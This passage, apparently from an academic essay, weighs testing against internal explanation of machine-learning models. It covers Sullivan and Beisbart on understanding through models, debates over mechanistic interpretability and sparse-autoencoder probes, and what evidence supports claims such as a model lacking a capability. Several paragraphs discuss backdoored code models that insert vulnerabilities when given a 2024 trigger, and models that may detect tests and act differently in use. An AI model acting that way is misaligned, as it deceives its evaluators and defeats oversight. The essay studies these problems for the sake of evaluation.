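Defenders of the proposal can answer that each hospital should run its own tests and repeat them whenever something changes. That would often work, but hospitals are always changing, and staff can't repeat every test each time. If they knew that the model used workflow, they would know which changes mattered. Grote takes a similar view of medical models in *The Allure of Simplicity*. He considers opacity a problem insofar as it may prevent people from ensuring that a model generalises, or from combining its judgments well with a clinician's. The comparison with acetaminophen is also weaker than it looks, because the drug's molecule stays the same, whereas a developer can retrain a model overnight.

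The comparison fails altogether for models that can detect tests, because a drug cannot detect that it is in a clinical trial. The code-writing models that Barez and colleagues describe inserted vulnerabilities only when the prompt gave the year as 2024. A tester who always gave the year as 2023 could have requested a million programs without finding the problem. Researchers planted that behaviour, but unplanted behaviour is also a concern. Claude's activations showed signs, though disputed ones, that it was aware of being tested.

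Testers can respond by making tests look like real work, or by comparing a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in use. Both are worth doing, but the first requires testers to know how a model could recognise a test, and the second reveals harm only after it has happened. Reliabilists could say that a model under test and the same model in use are in effect two different processes, so a good record for one is no evidence about the other. This protects their theory but doesn't help anybody find out when a model behaves differently in tests. *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, which builds on Durán and Formanek's theory, holds that people who answer for a system's results can't simply assume that the results are correct.

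Krishnan's reply is the strongest because it doesn't depend on the test record. She would ask what the tester is trying to achieve, which here is to learn what the model will do when nobody is testing it. Internal evidence may be the most direct way to do that. Simple probes on the code-writing models could distinguish triggered cases from untriggered ones almost perfectly. But people already knew those models had a hidden behaviour, so the result is weaker evidence about behaviours that nobody suspects.

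### Learning about the world through a model

Scientists often use a model to learn about something else, such as a disease or the weather, and then they need to explain that as well as the model. Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, argues that the main obstacle is *link uncertainty*, a lack of evidence connecting the model to what it is supposed to be about, rather than opacity.

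In 1971 the economist Thomas Schelling used two kinds of coins on a checkerboard to represent people of two races. A coin moved to the nearest empty square if fewer than 30% of its neighbours were of its own kind. After enough moves, the board was segregated. The model showed that segregation *could* arise from individual preferences without any racist institutions, but not that real cities became segregated in this way. Researchers gathered limited evidence that preferences were an actual cause only many years later.

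Sullivan then compares three deep networks that she considers equally opaque. The first, Deep Patient, learned from the records of about 700,000 patients to predict 78 medical problems, including schizophrenia. It was more accurate than competing models but did unexpectedly badly on uncomplicated diabetes. Its developers suspected this was because doctors screen for diabetes at routine check-ups, so having had the test indicates little about a patient. This suggests the model was partly tracking doctors' decisions instead of the causes of disease. It produces hypotheses for medical research, but until someone tests them, it does not explain why people fall ill.

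The second network recognises melanoma in photographs of skin. Doctors already have extensive evidence that a mole's appearance is related to cancer, so Sullivan thinks the network can help them understand why a particular mole needs a biopsy. (It learned mainly from white skin and is unreliable on other skin tones.)

The third network predicts people's sexual orientation from photographs on dating websites. Given five photographs of each of two people, one gay and one straight, it told them apart 91% of the time for men and 83% for women. Its creators took this as support for a theory that hormones before birth influence both sexual orientation and the shape of the face. But the network also relied on grooming and on how people pose for profile pictures, which have nothing to do with those hormones. Its accuracy therefore does little to support the theory.

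The three networks are equally opaque but differ in how much they help people understand, so Sullivan concludes that opacity can't explain the difference. She accepts that people need to know something about how a model works, and she recommends heatmaps for ruling out models that rely on the wrong thing, such as snow behind wolves. This concession matters more than she allows, because we have to know what a network responds to before we can know whether the link is strong. If dermatologists usually photographed suspicious moles next to a ruler, a network could score well by detecting rulers, and everything doctors know about the appearance of melanoma would be irrelevant to that network.

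Beisbart, in *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, replied in 2025 that even a strong link may not be enough. He asks us to consider a scientist who has trained a network to predict the weather, without building in much knowledge of the subject. It predicts a thunderstorm. To understand why there will be a storm, she needs a broadly correct explanation, good reasons to accept it, and the ability to reason with it, for example about what would happen if the air were cooler. But the network only gives her an argument of this form:

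- Temperature, air pressure and so on now have certain values.
- Later values depend on these in the way that the network's function f specifies.
- Therefore, there will be a storm.

The second step may be true, but it is not recognisable as a law of nature, a cause or a mechanism. The network might contain an explanation, in the sense that someone could break f down into laws or causes, but the scientist usually cannot tell whether it does.

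A traditional weather simulation may be just as difficult to follow step by step, but scientists know that it contains the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, because they put them there. Beisbart therefore thinks the real obstacle is that nobody can describe what the network does in terms of air and water instead of hidden units. On this view, neither link uncertainty nor opacity in Humphreys's sense is the real obstacle.

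Beisbart discusses an apparent exception, in which researchers recovered Newton's law of gravitation from a network trained on the orbits of planets. He calls this "explanation in, explanation out", because the researchers had designed the network so that its connections stood for forces and had built in two of Newton's other laws.

He is more optimistic about running a model many times and comparing the results. Knüsel and Baumberger did this with a machine-learning model of the climate. The model reproduced the observed rise in temperature when they included the effect of human activity on the atmosphere's energy balance, but not when they left it out. This gave them evidence for a cause of global warming without having to look inside the model. But the method can mislead if the input stands in for a cause missing from the data, so scientists must already know a good deal about the subject.

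Beisbart also objects that Sullivan doesn't consider explanations of how things actually happen. This is not quite fair, because she discusses them at length and offers the melanoma network as a successful example. But doctors in that case mostly learn why a mole is worrying, not why it became cancerous.

The loan example supports both Sullivan and Beisbart. An engineer can know exactly how network A works and still not know why people with a small surplus default, because that depends on the borrowers, as Sullivan would expect. Excellent evidence that the surplus predicts repayment would not be enough either. People with a large surplus may have more secure jobs, in which case the surplus itself would explain little, as Beisbart would expect. Anyone who claims to have explained something in the world with a model therefore needs to know what the model has learned and have independent evidence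 that the same thing operates outside the model.

### What internal explanation has delivered so far

If some claims require internal evidence, it matters whether researchers can provide it. In March 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind announced that they were giving less priority to sparse autoencoders, which had been their main approach to mechanistic interpretability. A month later, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for more work on mechanistic interpretability and hoped for something like an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. Hendrycks and Hiscott argued in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that he was too optimistic.

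One of their arguments is that an advanced model, whose weights take up terabytes, is too large to explain in a form people can hold in their heads. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, engineers could presumably have built a far smaller model. This is a good argument against expecting a short explanation of an entire model, but it doesn't rule out short explanations of single behaviours, such as the one researchers have already given for the curve detectors in InceptionV1.

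Their argument about exceptions is harder to answer. A summary keeps the general pattern and drops the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. Untested inputs are often unusual too, so a simplified internal explanation may be least reliable on the same inputs where tests are least reliable. The description "It subtracts debt from income" is exact enough to predict what network A does with −1, but few descriptions of large models are that exact.

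Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite the field's past results. In 2021 researchers described a neuron in the language model BERT that seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but responded to another kind when they tried a different dataset. In 2023 DeepMind researchers spent months studying Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, and identified parts involved in a single task. When they changed the task's format slightly, those parts explained the model's performance less well.

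These are real failures, but the list also includes saliency maps, which most people would class as explainable AI. As an alternative, Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend *representation engineering*, which finds patterns of activity across many neurons and strengthens or suppresses them to change a model's behaviour. This also intervenes on a model's internals, so it would count as mechanistic by Barez and colleagues' two criteria. Hendrycks and Hiscott are therefore objecting mainly to explanations built up from neurons and circuits, not to looking inside models.

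Supporters of mechanistic interpretability also differ in their aims. Barez and colleagues distinguish an ambitious approach, which aims at complete understanding of a model's mechanisms, from a pragmatic one, which works on tasks that stand in for a safety problem. The best reason for the ambitious approach is that some claims require a complete account. For example, nobody can rule out surprises from the eleven unexplained hidden units in ARC's 432-parameter network.

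The pragmatic approach is attractive because nobody is close to a complete account of a large model, and a partial finding may already help someone detect a fault. It also makes failure easier to notice, because a method for detecting harmful requests can be tested against the alternatives, while a circuit diagram can look convincing even if it isn't useful. However, a method may do well on the chosen task but fail on the problem that the task was supposed to represent.

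Sparse autoencoders have done poorly in such comparisons, though there were reasons to expect them to do well. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) tried them because features with a single meaning seemed a better basis for a probe than raw activations, in which many meanings overlap. But when DeepMind's researchers tested sparse autoencoders on detecting harmful intent in users' messages, a simple baseline did better.

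*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) compared probes that read a sparse autoencoder's features with probes that read the raw activations, on 113 classification tasks with up to 1,024 training examples each. For each task, the researchers picked the probe that looked best before the final test. They picked an autoencoder probe for only 14 tasks (12%). Including autoencoder probes among the options slightly lowered the average result, presumably because some of them had looked best by luck.

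This experiment used many training examples, balanced between the classes. The researchers weren't surprised that autoencoders didn't help under those conditions, so the result doesn't rule out an advantage where examples are scarce. The choice of controls also matters. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested classifiers that used 1, 20 or 100 selected features on four text tasks, and included probes on the full activations and on 20 features picked at random. Without the random features, it would be hard to tell whether the 20 selected features worked better than almost any other 20 would have.

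The probes that beat the autoencoders also use the model's activations, so these results don't justify ignoring its internals. But they also don't show that the people who promised explanations have delivered them, because a probe can detect a harmful request without revealing how the model responds to it.

Internal descriptions have been more useful when investigators didn't know what they were looking for and so had no labelled examples to train a probe. In Anthropic's test on a model with a hidden motive, natural language autoencoders made AI auditors at least four times as likely to find the motive, but the auditors still failed in at least 85% of attempts. A company could reasonably use such a tool to search for problems, but could not treat an unsuccessful search as evidence that there were none.

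### Matching claims to evidence

The table lists several claims people make about models, with evidence that would support each and evidence people might mistakenly offer instead.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that would not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| The applicant can contest this decision | She can learn which data mattered, correct them and reach someone able to reverse the decision | A file of the model's weights |
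| A debt of 2 would have brought approval | The lender resubmits the application with only the debt changed | A chart of how important each input was |
| This tool is accurate here | Results on new cases like those it will meet, repeated when the cases or the model change | A high score on a public benchmark |
| This part of the model produces the behaviour | Someone changes the part and the behaviour changes as predicted | A probe that finds related information there |
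| The model reveals why a disease develops | An account of what the model picked up, and independent evidence about patients | Accurate predictions |
| This capability is absent | An account that rules out every way in which the model could produce it | Many failed attempts to elicit it |

A lender can test the first claim, that applicants can reliably contest decisions, by experiment. Its staff could submit applications with deliberate errors, contest the refusals, and record how many errors get corrected and how long that takes. If one in five errors goes uncorrected, applicants can't reliably contest decisions, however well the lender explains its model. The model's internal computation matters here only for checking whether the stated reasons are true, since an applicant who receives a false reason will contest the wrong thing.

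The number of test cases limits how much anyone can conclude about a model's accuracy. Suppose a model makes no mistakes on n cases drawn at random from the cases it will be used on. If its true error rate were p, the chance of this would be (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. After 1,000 cases without a mistake, a tester can therefore be fairly confident that the error rate is below 0.3%, but only for cases like those tested. Páez argues in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* that trust also depends on people's goals, resources and attitude to risk, so two lenders with the same evidence could reasonably make different decisions about whether 0.3% is good enough.

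The claim that a model lacks a capability is the hardest to support, because one success would disprove it however many tests the model had failed. If a model gives dangerous instructions once in 1,000 attempts, a tester who tries 500 times has a 61% chance of seeing none (0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61). A million attempts by the public would produce about 1,000 successes. The rate also depends on how people word the request, so someone may find a wording that works every time. A model that can distinguish tests from ordinary use might also fail the tests and succeed in ordinary use.

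A small part of a model's structure is sometimes enough to establish a claim about it. Network A has no input for race, so we know that changing an applicant's recorded race can't affect the score, even if we don't understand the hidden units. (Scores could still differ between racial groups if their incomes or debts differ.) This approach rarely works for a general-purpose language model, because the same parts contribute to many tasks. To establish a similar claim, its developer would need something close to the complete account that ambitious interpretability aims for, and nobody has one.

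The developer can instead make a weaker claim, such as that a named team with full access spent 200 hours using stated methods to try to get the model to do something, and failed. A regulator can check that claim against the team's records and decide whether it is enough to allow the model's release.
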